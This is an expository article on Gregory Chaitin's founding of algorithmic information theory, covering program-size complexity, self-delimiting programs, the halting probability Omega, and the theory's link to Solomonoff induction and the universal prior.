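# Gregory Chaitin's founding of algorithmic information theory and its kinship with Solomonoff induction

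## Chaitin's 1966 paper and the shortest program for a sequence

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher on inductive reasoning, Andrei Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician, and Gregory Chaitin, then an undergraduate in New York, each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. Claude Shannon's older information theory deals with sources of messages. Sender and receiver agree in advance on the possible messages and their probabilities, and the theory gives the average number of bits per message. It is of little use for measuring the information in a single object. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, points out that Dostoevsky wrote at most 16 novels, so anyone who takes those novels as the list of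 possible messages must conclude that *The Brothers Karamazov* contains at most 4 bits.

### Programs, machines and plain complexity

Here are two strings of 24 binary digits:

110110110110110110110110

100111010001101011110010

The first string is 110 repeated eight times. The second looks like the record of 24 coin tosses. A fair coin produces either string with the same probability, 2^(−24), so probability does not explain why only the second looks random. The strings differ in how briefly they can be described. "Print 110 eight times" specifies the first, and the instruction would grow very little if the string ran to three million digits. The second follows no apparent rule, so an instruction for printing it would have to contain the digits themselves.

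To make this remark exact, we need an exact definition of an instruction. The usual choice is a program for a Turing machine, the idealized computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. The machine has a tape of squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, a finite set of states, and a finite table. For each combination of current state and scanned symbol, the table gives the next action (write a symbol, move the tape, halt) and the next state. Turing also found that a single machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other when given a description of it.

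Let D be any machine that takes a binary string p as its program. The program-size complexity of a string x on D is the length of the shortest p for which D outputs x and halts. Many writers call this Kolmogorov complexity. If every binary string can be a program, it is called plain complexity, written C(x).

The definition still depends on D, and any single string can be given a very short program by choosing D to suit it. For example, a machine could be built to print all of *The Brothers Karamazov* when given the one-digit program 0. The invariance theorem limits this dependence by showing that switching from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines but not on the string.

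The proof puts a translator in front of the program. List all machines in some mechanical order as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Let U be a machine that counts the zeros at the start of its input, stops counting at the first 1, and then runs machine number i, where i is the count, on whatever follows. If p is the shortest program for x on Tᵢ, then i zeros, a 1 and p together form a program for x on U. Therefore

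C_U(x) ≤ C_Tᵢ(x) + i + 1.

Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Incompleteness* (1992) uses the same device but puts the tag after the program, again adding i + 1 bits. If a second machine can also simulate every other machine with a fixed number of extra bits, the inequality holds in both directions, and the two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Mathematicians write such a bounded difference as O(1).

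The constant may be large, and for short strings it can outweigh everything else. Shen remarks that it makes no sense to ask which of two strings of 15 and 11 digits has the higher complexity, since the answer depends on the machine. The same is true of the two 24-digit strings above, which only illustrate a theory that is useful for long strings.

### Most strings have no short program

No string of length n has a complexity much above n, because a program can always contain the string as a table, plus a fixed number of bits that instruct the machine to print it. Some strings have much shorter programs. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, gives the example of n ones in a row, which needs about log₂ n bits to state n and a constant number for the printing loop. For a million ones, log₂ n is about 20.

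Such strings are rare, for the simple reason that there are few short programs. Consider the strings of length n that have a program more than 10 bits shorter than n. Such a program has at most n − 11 bits, and the number of binary strings up to that length is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, and there are 2^n strings of length n. So fewer than 1 string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter. Tossing a coin n times will almost certainly produce a string with complexity close to n, which is why incompressible strings are called random. Randomness in a finite string is a matter of degree, and the gap between length and complexity measures how far a string falls short of it.

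No program can take any string and report its complexity. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The number one million takes 20 bits to write, and the rest of the second program has some fixed length, perhaps a few thousand bits. This short program would therefore print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the fixed part were longer than a million bits, replacing the million with a large enough number would restore the contradiction. The argument follows Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be defined in fewer than a given number of words.

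The size of a compressed file, plus a constant for the decompressor, still gives an upper bound on the complexity of the original. But nobody can prove in general that no shorter program exists. Chaitin had met this difficulty in a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. In his 1974 account, he recalls that they could not even begin to prove that a program of, say, 28 instructions for printing the prime numbers was the shortest possible.

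### Counting states

In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1966, Chaitin measured the size of a program by the number of states of a Turing machine, rather than in bits as the modern definition does. He had worked out the results in the summer of 1965, at eighteen, between his first and second years at City College. By his own later account, he first had the idea of defining randomness through incompressibility while he was in high school, in an essay for an entrance examination. He then forgot it until he read John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on games in which a player does best to choose moves at random.

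The machines in Part 1 of the paper have N states and M tape symbols, including the blank, 0 and 1. Each machine's table has N rows and M columns. The machine starts on a blank tape and receives no separate input, so the table itself is the program. For a string S, Chaitin writes L_M(S) for the smallest number of states a machine needs to print S and halt. He first asks how many states the hardest strings of length n require.

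A simple method uses one row, or state, for each digit, so n states are always enough to write a sequence of n digits. Chaitin prints an eight-row table that writes 01100101 this way. But n states are far more than necessary, because each entry in the table names a next state, and a choice among N states carries log₂ N bits. A table with N rows and M entries per row therefore holds about NM log₂ N bits. Some of these bits are wasted, because renumbering the states does not change what the machine does. To remove the waste, Chaitin redesigned the machine and ordered the rows so that each row needed one fewer next-state number. He replaced that number with a mark for "the following row" or, where that was not possible, a mark that lets the machine find the right row by counting. This leaves about (M − 1)N log₂ N bits, all of which can affect the machine's behaviour.

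The answer then comes from two bounds that meet. There are 2^n strings of length n, each requires a different program, and so (M − 1)N log₂ N must be at least about n. This gives a minimum of roughly n/((M − 1) log₂ n) states. For the other direction Chaitin constructed a program that reaches the minimum. Nearly all of its rows have freely chosen next states, and each choice encodes a block of digits. A much smaller second section converts each choice into a run of blank squares on the tape, and a third section of fixed size counts the blanks, writes the count in binary and joins the blocks together. The hardest strings of length n thus need about

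n/((M − 1) log₂ n)

states, in the sense that the ratio of the true number to the formula tends to 1 as n grows. With three symbols and a million digits, the formula gives about 25,000 states. Most strings are nearly as hard as the hardest. For any fixed power s, at most a fraction 1/n^s of the strings of length n fall short of the formula by more than a margin that vanishes in proportion as n grows.

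Shannon had proposed the product NM as a measure of what a Turing machine can calculate, but Chaitin's formula suggests that N(M − 1) is a better measure.

Part 1 also shows that the share of zeros in the hardest strings tends to one half, as people expect of random strings. Comparatively few strings have a share of zeros that differs from one half by more than some fixed amount. One can therefore specify such a string S by its length and its place in a list of these strings, ordered from most to least lopsided. If more than three quarters of the digits are zeros, the place in the list takes only about 0.81n bits, and S needs hardly more states than the hardest strings of that shorter length. Chaitin also proved that the most economical program tables, when written out as binary strings, approach equal shares of zeros and ones.

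### Programs that join end to end

In Part 2 Chaitin changed the design of the machine. An ordinary Turing machine can move from any row of its table to any other, but what he called a bounded-transfer Turing machine can move at most b rows up or down, where b is fixed. He first showed that the restricted machine can still compute whatever an ordinary one can. If b is large enough, a program can write the description of any ordinary Turing machine on the tape, row after row, and then move into a universal program in the last rows of the table. A second proof replaces each long jump with a series of small ones and counts the remaining distance on the tape.

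Each entry now gives the next row by its distance from the present one, so a block of rows works in the same way wherever it stands in the table. This makes it possible to join programs. A program for one string followed by a program for another prints the two strings in succession. If L(C_n) is the number of states that the hardest strings of length n require, then

L(C_(n+m)) ≤ L(C_n) + L(C_m).

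Each row also holds a fixed number of bits, because the number of possible next rows no longer grows with the table. L(C_n) must therefore be at least some constant times n. From these two facts Chaitin showed that L(C_n)/n tends to a limit a*, greater than 0 and less than 1, so the number of states grows in proportion to the length of the string. This is much closer to a count of bits than the formula of Part 1, though a* remains unknown and depends on b.

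Part 2 also contains an early proof that program size is uncomputable. If a program could calculate L(S) for every S, another program, given n, could find a hardest string of length n using about log₂ n states plus a constant. But the hardest strings need about a*n states, so no such program can exist. In his 1992 book, Chaitin reproached himself for overlooking an immediate consequence of this proof, that a formal system of axioms can prove only a limited amount of complexity for any specific string. He noticed it in 1970, and explained that he had been so interested in randomness that he forgot about incompleteness.

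### The scientist and the ray of light

In Part 3, Chaitin illustrates the purpose of the mathematics with a scientist observing an isolated system. Each second, the scientist writes 1 if the system emits a ray of light and 0 if it does not. After collecting a few thousand digits, beginning 0110101110, the scientist looks for a law. Merely listing the digits under the heading "My Scientific Theory" would satisfy nobody. If the scientist finds a program that is short compared with the record and calculates all of it, there is a pattern, and the shorter the program, the greater the pattern.

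Chaitin thought that scientists do reason in this way. They generally consider a simple theory that accounts for the facts better, or likelier to be true, than one with many assumptions. A theory is simple in this sense if it contains few arbitrary choices, even if it is hard to use. General relativity counts as a model of simplicity, although its predictions require very long calculations. A theory with about as many arbitrary elements as the data have bits deserves suspicion. Chaitin offered this argument as an analogy, and he proved nothing in the paper about whether the shortest program for past observations will predict the next flash.

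A finite binary string is patternless, or random, if no other string of its length requires a much longer program. An infinite sequence is random if all its initial segments are. The definition applies whether program size is measured in states or bits, because it compares a string with the strings of the same length that require the longest programs.

Earlier attempts to define randomness had started from infinite sequences. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, who began this work, called a sequence random if its digits have limiting frequencies that stay the same in every subsequence picked out by an admissible rule. Alonzo Church later used the theory of computation to specify which rules are admissible. Chaitin kept Church's reliance on computability but rejected the rest of the approach. He sided with the philosopher Karl Popper, who had wanted to analyse randomness in finite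 sequences before infinite ones, and to derive the limiting frequencies from the sequence's randomness. Popper wrote that he had not managed to do this. Chaitin's theorem on zeros and ones achieves part of this aim, because the even split follows from the length of the program and is not part of the definition.

Chaitin's definition depends on the choice of computer, which he admitted seemed rather arbitrary. He replied that two quite different machines had both led to precise definitions with provable statistical properties. This is a weaker answer than the invariance theorem, which says that the complexities on different machines agree to within a constant. The paper uses a universal program in its proofs, but it does not prove that theorem or show that the two kinds of machine pick out the same strings as patternless. Chaitin also considers only the shortest program that prints a string,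 not the probability that a program made of coin tosses would print it.

### The sequel of 1969

Chaitin's 1969 sequel, *On the length of programs for computing finite binary sequences: statistical considerations*, took up the programme of Part 3 for finite and infinite sequences. It constructs a specific infinite sequence whose initial segments all need close to the maximum number of Turing-machine states. Chaitin later called this construction laborious. The bounded-transfer machine proved harder to handle. Chaitin wrote in the abstract that he did not understand it well enough to treat it completely, and had therefore introduced another machine that avoids the difficulties. One obstacle already appears in the 1966 paper, where the bound on the number of easy strings has awkward correction terms that would disappear if L(C_n) were computable.

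Chaitin reached the modern definition with the new machine, an abstract computer that turns one binary string into another. The size of a program is its length in bits. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, credit him with a proper definition of Kolmogorov complexity "at the end of his paper". That description fits the 1969 sequel, since the 1966 paper ends with a remark of von Neumann's on random digits. Shen's bibliography also points to Section 9 of the 1969 paper. The table of a Turing machine shows where the program ends, but a bare string of bits does not. Chaitin recognized only in 1974 that the change of unit had lost this property, and he came to regard the loss as a mistake.

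## Self-delimiting programs and the 1975 paper

Programs in plain complexity do not indicate where they end. Chaitin's 1987 book *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists two resulting problems: the complexity of a pair can exceed the sum of its members' complexities, and the probability that a random program halts has no natural definition. A third problem concerns infinite sequences.

### Where plain complexity fails

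Suppose that 10 is a program for x and 110 is a program for y. Joined together they form 10110, which doesn't show where the first program ends. Extra bits are needed to mark the boundary, and a counting argument shows that no encoding avoids the need for them. Take all pairs of strings whose lengths add up to N. There are N + 1 ways to divide N between the two lengths and 2^N pairs for each way, so there are (N + 1)2^N pairs in all. But fewer than 2^(N+c+1) programs have N + c bits or fewer, so c must grow to about log₂ N before there are enough programs for all the pairs. Some pair therefore has a complexity of about N + log₂ N, although the complexities of its two members add up to at most N plus a constant.

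The trouble with probability is simpler. Coin tosses produce any particular string of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so this is the obvious weight to give a program of n bits. The weights of the 2^n strings of length n add up to 1, so the sum over all lengths is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Counting only the programs that halt does not help, because on a universal machine of this kind at least a fixed fraction of the programs of each length halt.

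Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who worked with Kolmogorov, proved that in every infinite sequence, the plain complexity of the first n digits sometimes falls below n by more than any fixed constant. Randomness for infinite sequences therefore can't be defined, as one would like, by requiring that this complexity never fall more than a constant below n. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) quotes his recollection of explaining the result to Kolmogorov on a train to the Caucasus in March 1965.

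*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof that every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings whose plain complexity is at most n − log₂ n plus a constant, where n is the length of the beginning. The proof uses the fact that a string's length can carry information about its contents. Suppose a sequence begins 100111010001. Putting a 1 in front of the first three digits, 100, gives 1100, which is 12 in binary. A program for the first 12 digits then needs to contain only the last nine, 111010001. The machine counts nine digits and calculates that the full string has 12, because 12 is the only number that exceeds the whole part of its base-2 logarithm by nine. It then writes 12 in binary and drops the leading 1 to recover the missing 100. (Near a power of two there may be two possible lengths, and one extra bit decides between them.) The same method works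 with the first four digits, the first five and so on, which gives infinitely many such beginnings. Complexity need not fall much lower than this, since *Randomness* reports that sequences of high complexity stay above n − log n − 2 log log n.

### The program as a code word

In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (*Journal of the ACM*, 1975), Chaitin took his remedy from communication engineering. He described a computer as the decoder at the receiving end of a noiseless channel, with programs as the code words and the output as the decoded message. To separate successive messages without punctuation, engineers use codes in which no code word is the beginning of another. Chaitin likewise required that no program be the beginning of another, which restored the property that the state tables of 1966 had.

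Chaitin's machine has two tapes. The program is on a finite tape that the machine can only read, and only from left to right. The other tape is for working and for the output. A computation succeeds only if the machine halts with its reading head on the last bit of the program. No blank square follows the program, so the bits themselves must determine when the machine stops. If it halts successfully at the end of a program p, it will also halt there when p is the start of a longer program, because it has read the same bits up to that point. The longer program then fails because some of it remains unread, so no successful program is the beginning of another.

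Chaitin also proved the converse, that such a machine can compute any computable function whose valid programs have this property. The machine lists the valid programs and reads another bit only when the bits read so far begin a listed program but don't complete it. Ordinary programming languages can have this property too. In LISP, for example, an expression ends where its parentheses balance.

The length of the shortest self-delimiting program for x is its prefix complexity, K(x), which Chaitin writes H(x). The universal machine that reads i zeros and a 1 and then imitates machine number i still works, because both the tag and the program that follows it are self-delimiting. The invariance theorem therefore also holds for K.

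The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a small prefix-free set. The message 110010111 can be divided into them in only one way, as 110, 0, 10, 111. Their weights are

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

The Kraft inequality states that the weights in any prefix-free set add up to at most 1. To see why, let each string stand for the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. The string 0 covers the left half of this interval, 10 covers the third quarter, and 110 and 111 cover an eighth each. A string of n digits covers a stretch of length 2^(−n), and two stretches overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other. The stretches of a prefix-free set therefore don't overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

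This fixes the first two defects. A program for x can now be followed by a program for y with no marker between them, so K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + O(1). The weights of all halting programs also have a finite sum.

### Handing out code words

The Kraft inequality limits the lengths of the codewords in a prefix-free code. Chaitin's Theorem 3.2 proves a converse by showing how to build a machine from a list of requests, each for a program of a given length that outputs a given string. The list may be infinite, and the requests arrive one at a time. A request for a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and if the weights add up to at most 1, there is a machine that satisfies every request.

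The rule is to grant each request the first string of the right length that is still available, meaning that it neither begins nor extends a string already granted. Suppose the requests are for lengths 1, 3 and 2. The first receives 0. The second cannot have a string beginning with 0, and so receives 100. For the third, 00 and 01 extend the string 0, and 10 is the beginning of 100, so it receives 11. On the unit line the result is:

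```
0                              1/2     5/8     3/4              1
|               0               |  100  | free  |      11       |
```

The free eighth belongs to 101 and could satisfy one more request for three bits.

The free space might break into pieces too small to use. Chaitin credits Nicholas Pippenger with a proof that this cannot happen. Under the rule, the free pieces always have different lengths, each a power of 1/2, increasing from left to right. If every free piece were shorter than a requested length of 2^(−n), their total length would also be less than 2^(−n), because 2^(−n−1) + 2^(−n−2) + … up to any finite point is less than 2^(−n). The request would then push the total weight above 1, contrary to the assumption.

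### Short programs and probable outputs

The weights 2^(−|p|) of self-delimiting programs p, where |p| is the length of p in bits, sum to at most 1. Chaitin could therefore define the algorithmic probability m(x), which he writes P(x), as the sum of the weights of all programs that output x. Equivalently, m(x) is the probability that the universal machine outputs x and halts when each program bit it reads comes from a fair coin toss.

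The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so m(x) is at least that large. It might be very much larger. A string could conceivably have no program under 1,000 bits and yet have so many programs of 1,100 bits that coin tosses produce it quite often. Chaitin's central result, Theorem 3.5, rules this out:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1).

To prove it, he constructs a machine that gives a short code word to any string with a high probability, however that probability arises. No program can calculate m(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below. It runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and whenever one halts with output x, it adds that program's weight to a running total for x. The total never exceeds m(x) and gets arbitrarily close to it.

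For each n, when the total for x is first found to exceed 2^(−n), we request a program for x of n + 1 bits. If m(x) is 0.3, the total eventually passes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and all smaller powers of 2, so we request programs of 3, 4, 5 and more bits. These requests have a total weight of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4, which is less than 0.3. Similarly, the requests for any string x have a total weight of at most m(x). Since the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so do the weights of all the requests, and Theorem 3.2 supplies the machine.

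On that machine, the shortest program for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. The machine decodes a code word by repeating the process of running programs and assigning code words until it finds the string assigned to that code word. The universal machine can simulate this machine with a fixed number of extra bits, so K(x) exceeds −log₂ m(x) by at most a constant.

Together, the longer programs for x therefore raise its probability by at most a constant factor over the shortest one's contribution. It also follows that x has few programs close to the minimum length. Any program at most n bits longer than the shortest has a weight of at least 2^(−K(x)−n), and these weights sum to at most m(x), so there are at most 2^(n+O(1)) such programs. Setting n = 0 shows that the number of shortest programs has a bound that is the same for every string.

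The construction also works if the running totals come from another self-delimiting machine, so no such machine produces x with a probability greater than a constant times m(x), where the constant depends on the machine but not on x. This bound makes such weights useful for prediction, the purpose for which Solomonoff introduced them. Like the invariance theorem, the result is informative only for long strings.

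### The chain rule

In Shannon's theory, the information in two messages together equals the information in the first plus the information that the second adds once the first is known. Chaitin wanted the same equation for individual strings, with only a bounded error. Let x* be the shortest program for x (the first in order, if there are several), and let K(y | x*) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs y when the machine has x* on its work tape. Then

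K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

One direction only requires joining two programs. The program tape holds x*, followed by the shortest program that computes y from x*. A suitable machine reads x*, computes x, keeps x* for the second calculation and then computes y. The shortest program for the pair is therefore no longer than the two programs combined, plus a constant.

The other direction uses the requests again. A machine given x* lists every program q that outputs a pair whose first member is x. If the second member is y, the machine requests a program for y of |q| − K(x) + c bits, where c is a constant. These requests can all be met because the pairs that begin with x have a combined probability of at most a constant times m(x), since a machine that prints only the first member of each pair would output x at least that often. Subtracting K(x) from each length multiplies the weights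 by 2^(K(x)), which offsets the factor m(x) and leaves only a constant that c compensates for. The shortest program for the pair thus yields a program for y of K(x,y) − K(x) + c bits.

The machine needs K(x) to submit these requests, which is why the rule gives it x* and not x. It can obtain x by running x*, and K(x) by counting the bits of x*, but it cannot calculate K(x) from x alone. In an appendix, Chaitin shows that this difference matters by taking y = K(x). Describing x and K(x) together takes no more bits than describing x, up to a constant, because K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. If the rule held with x alone, some fixed number of bits would therefore always be enough to compute K(x) from x. Each x would then leave only a bounded number of candidates for K(x), and Chaitin proves that a program could use this to find the correct value for infinitely many strings.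 An argument like Berry's paradox shows that this is impossible. According to a result that the logician Robert Solovay communicated to Chaitin, the missing information can reach about log₂ n bits for strings of length n.

With x* as the condition, the information that x contains about y, K(y) − K(y | x*), equals, up to a constant, both the information that y contains about x and K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), as in Shannon's theory. The paper's title refers to these identities.

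### What a program pays to show its end

The price of all this is length. One simple way to make a string self-delimiting is to write every digit twice and finish with 01, which doubles the size. It is much cheaper to treat only the length in this way and then copy the digits as they stand. A million is a number of 20 binary digits, so a string of a million digits needs 42 bits of preamble. The best preamble is the shortest program for the length n, and so every string of length n satisfies

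K(x) ≤ n + K(n) + O(1).

Most strings come close to this bound. At most a fraction 2^(−k+O(1)) of the strings of length n have a prefix complexity more than k bits below n + K(n). Chaitin therefore calls a string x of length n random if K(x) is approximately n + K(n).

K(n) is usually about log₂ n. It cannot stay at or below log₂ n for all large n, because the numbers 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it never exceeds log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n by more than a constant. For general strings, Miller derives Solovay's formula K(x) = C(x) + C(C(x)), with an error of the order of C(C(C(x))), in *Contrasting Plain and Prefix-Free Kolmogorov Complexity*. Prefix complexity thus exceeds plain complexity by at most about the logarithm of the string's length.

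The two measures can nevertheless rank strings differently. A string whose prefix complexity is within a constant of the maximum also has nearly maximal plain complexity, but a string with nearly maximal plain complexity can fall short of the maximum prefix complexity by any margin. Miller also gives new proofs of Andrei Muchnik's theorem that, for any number d, there are two strings such that the first is more complex by at least d bits on the plain measure and the second is more complex by at least d bits on the prefix measure.

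### Random sequences and the halting probability

The extra bits allow a definition of randomness for infinite sequences. Chaitin calls a sequence random if there is a constant c such that the prefix complexity of its first n digits exceeds n − c for every n. Martin-Löf's trick no longer works because it relied on information carried by the program's length, which a self-delimiting program has to encode in its own bits.

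Coin tossing produces such a sequence with probability 1. The chance that the first n tosses have a prefix complexity below n is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the complexity falls below n for only finitely many n.

Martin-Löf had already defined random sequences as those that pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, describe his definition as the first whose random sequences obey the standard laws of probability, such as the strong law of large numbers. Claus-Peter Schnorr told Chaitin that this definition and Chaitin's own pick out the same sequences, a result that *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) credits to Schnorr and Levin. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) state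 it in a quantitative form: the extent to which a sequence fails the tests equals, up to a constant, the largest amount by which the prefix complexity of an initial segment falls short of its length. Because the statistical and program-length ideas of randomness are independent, their exact agreement once programs are self-delimiting is strong evidence that the change of definition was the right one.

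Chaitin then constructed a particular random sequence, the binary digits of the halting probability Ω. Ω is the probability that the universal machine halts when fed with coin tosses, and it equals the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt on the machine. The 1975 paper writes it with a small ω. Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt.

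Suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 101, so Ω lies between 0.625 and 0.75. If we run all programs in turn and add up the weights of those that halt, the total eventually passes 0.625. Any program of three bits or fewer that has not halted by then never will, because halting would add at least 0.125 and bring the total above 0.75, which is more than Ω. The same reasoning applies to any n, although the wait grows faster than any computable function of n.

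Once we know which programs of up to n bits halt, we can collect their outputs and print the first string not among them. This string has prefix complexity greater than n, and we computed it from the first n digits of Ω and a program of fixed size. Those digits therefore have prefix complexity greater than n − c, for some constant c. Ω is thus random by Chaitin's definition, even though it is a precisely defined number that a computer can approximate from below.

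The value of Ω depends on the choice of universal machine. For a machine based on LISP, Chaitin's 1987 book includes a complete program for approximating Ω. The program's tenth step gives a lower bound of 127/128, because 127 of the 128 seven-bit programs halt, so the first seven binary digits of that Ω are all 1. But an N-bit program can calculate at most N digits of Ω, plus a constant number, even if the digits are scattered.

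## How the universal prior drives Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence of symbols continues when nobody knows what produces it. Gács and Vitányi describe a conversation about this at the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff replied that continuing a sequence is not a problem of that kind. McCarthy then wondered whether a machine that had printed the sequence so far, and went on printing, would supply a reasonable continuation. The discussion ended without a way to choose among the many machines that print the same beginning but continue it differently.

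Bayes's rule starts from a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, and multiplies this by the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data. The rule does not supply the prior, so Solomonoff proposed deriving it from the length of programs.

### The attempts of 1960 and 1964

Solomonoff's report of 1960 gives a sequence the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest binary description, meaning a program for a general-purpose computer, has n digits. These weights run into the infinite sum that later led Chaitin to self-delimiting programs. Solomonoff's remedy was to multiply the weight of every description of length k by (1 − ε)^k, where ε is a small positive number. The descriptions of length k then have a total weight of (1 − ε)^k, and the sum over all lengths is

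1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the total is 100. But the choice of 0.01 is arbitrary, and the resulting factor makes a 1,000-bit description about 23,000 times less probable than its length alone would.

Basing weights on a single shortest description caused other difficulties in the report. Such weights are powers of two, and so are their ratios, which rules out a prediction of 0.3. The method also leaves out every other explanation that fits the data. In his two-part paper of 1964, Solomonoff added up the weights of all descriptions, and of all continuations of a certain length, and then let that length grow. He still offered versions of the ad hoc factor, but also a definition close to the modern one. He tentatively proposed another definition that combined all computable ways of assigning probabilities.

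### The universal prior

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the theory its present form around 1970. It uses a monotone machine, which reads its input tape in one direction only and writes its output tape in one direction only. The machine can't take back a digit once it has printed it, and it never needs to halt. If a universal monotone machine receives coin tosses as input, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

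M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p for x.

A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x, perhaps with more digits after it, and would no longer do so without its last bit. Under the universal prior M, the predicted probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish two kinds of program in this sum. Some contain a complete recipe for the output. Others contain the recipe for a random process and use the remaining input bits as its coin tosses. M therefore covers hypotheses about chance as well as fixed laws, and one can also write it as a mixture of such hypotheses:

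ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to an output beginning with x, and K(ν) is the prefix complexity of ν. The hypotheses are all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x). Researchers had long known that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the two definitions yield exactly the same class of priors, although a given mixture may need a different universal machine to reproduce it.

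Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with K = 5 and a source that always prints 1 with K = 10. The coin starts with 32 times the weight of the other hypothesis. Each observed 1 halves the coin's relative weight, so after five ones the two weights are equal, and the predicted probability of another 1 is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. After 15 ones, it is about 0.9995.

### Where prefix-freeness matters

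Chaitin's m(x) is the probability that a self-delimiting machine outputs exactly x and halts, whereas M(x) allows any digits to follow x. If x is a string of n zeros, M(x) stays above a fixed constant however large n becomes, because one short program prints zeros forever. But m(x) must tend to 0, since the values of m for all strings add up to at most 1. Prediction after a million zeros requires the probability that the next digit is also zero, which m does not measure.

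The monotone machine's programs need not form a prefix-free set, so a program that prints 0 can be the beginning of one that prints 01. But the minimal programs for any one string x are prefix-free, because an extension of a minimal program is not minimal. By the Kraft inequality, M(x) is therefore at most 1 without Solomonoff's factor.

The mixture relies on self-delimiting programs in a different way, to keep the sum of its weights finite. If the hypotheses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and K(ν) is the prefix complexity of ν's number, then by the Kraft inequality the weights 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1. Plain complexity would not work, because the plain complexity of a number i is at most log₂ i plus a constant, so the sum of the weights would be infinite.

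For programs that halt, the length K(x) of the shortest program for x determines the probability m(x) to within a constant factor, by Chaitin's coding theorem, K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1). The corresponding statement about M is false.

Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest input that makes the monotone machine print x, possibly followed by more digits. This input alone contributes 2^(−Km(x)) to M(x), so −log₂ M(x) is at most Km(x). According to Gács and Vitányi, Km(x) exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most about 2 log₂ Km(x). Researchers had conjectured that a constant bounds this gap, but Peter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983).

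Chaitin's proof fails for M because it uses separate code words for every string, with weights proportional to the strings' probabilities. That requires the probabilities to have a finite sum, as the values of m do. The values of M have an infinite sum because the strings of each length together keep at least some fixed share of the probability. The code words for x must therefore share space with those for its continuations. Gács turned this into a game in which a User makes growing requests for memory and a Server allocates space that it can't reuse. An item gets a short address only if enough of its space is in one piece, even if it has plenty in scattered fragments. His lower bound on the gap holds for infinitely many strings and grows extremely slowly with length. Day (2009) raised it to the order of the logarithm of the logarithm of the length.

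Even an error of a constant factor can change a prediction. If M(x0) and M(x1) are equal, doubling only M(x1) raises the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. The coding theorem alone therefore does not guarantee that a forecast from the shortest program will match Solomonoff's.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff published the main justification of his formula in 1978. Let μ be any computable source of binary digits, and compare the probability that M gives to a 1 at each step with the true probability under μ. The expected squared differences, added up over all steps, satisfy

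Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ ((ln 2)/2) K(μ).

The constant is exact for the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)); for a particular M, the complexity may shift by O(1).

The proof uses a property called dominance, which is that M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x. This holds because the mixture contains μ as one of its terms. The natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum of one term per digit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities of that digit, which is at least twice their squared difference, so the total expected squared error is at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

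For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 35. The expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is then below 3,500, even if the sequence runs forever. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence that alternates the binary digits of π with coin tosses. M's probability for the correct digit approaches 1 on the digits of π and 1/2 on the coin tosses. No short program prints the sequence, because half of its digits are random, but the error is limited because the source has a short description.

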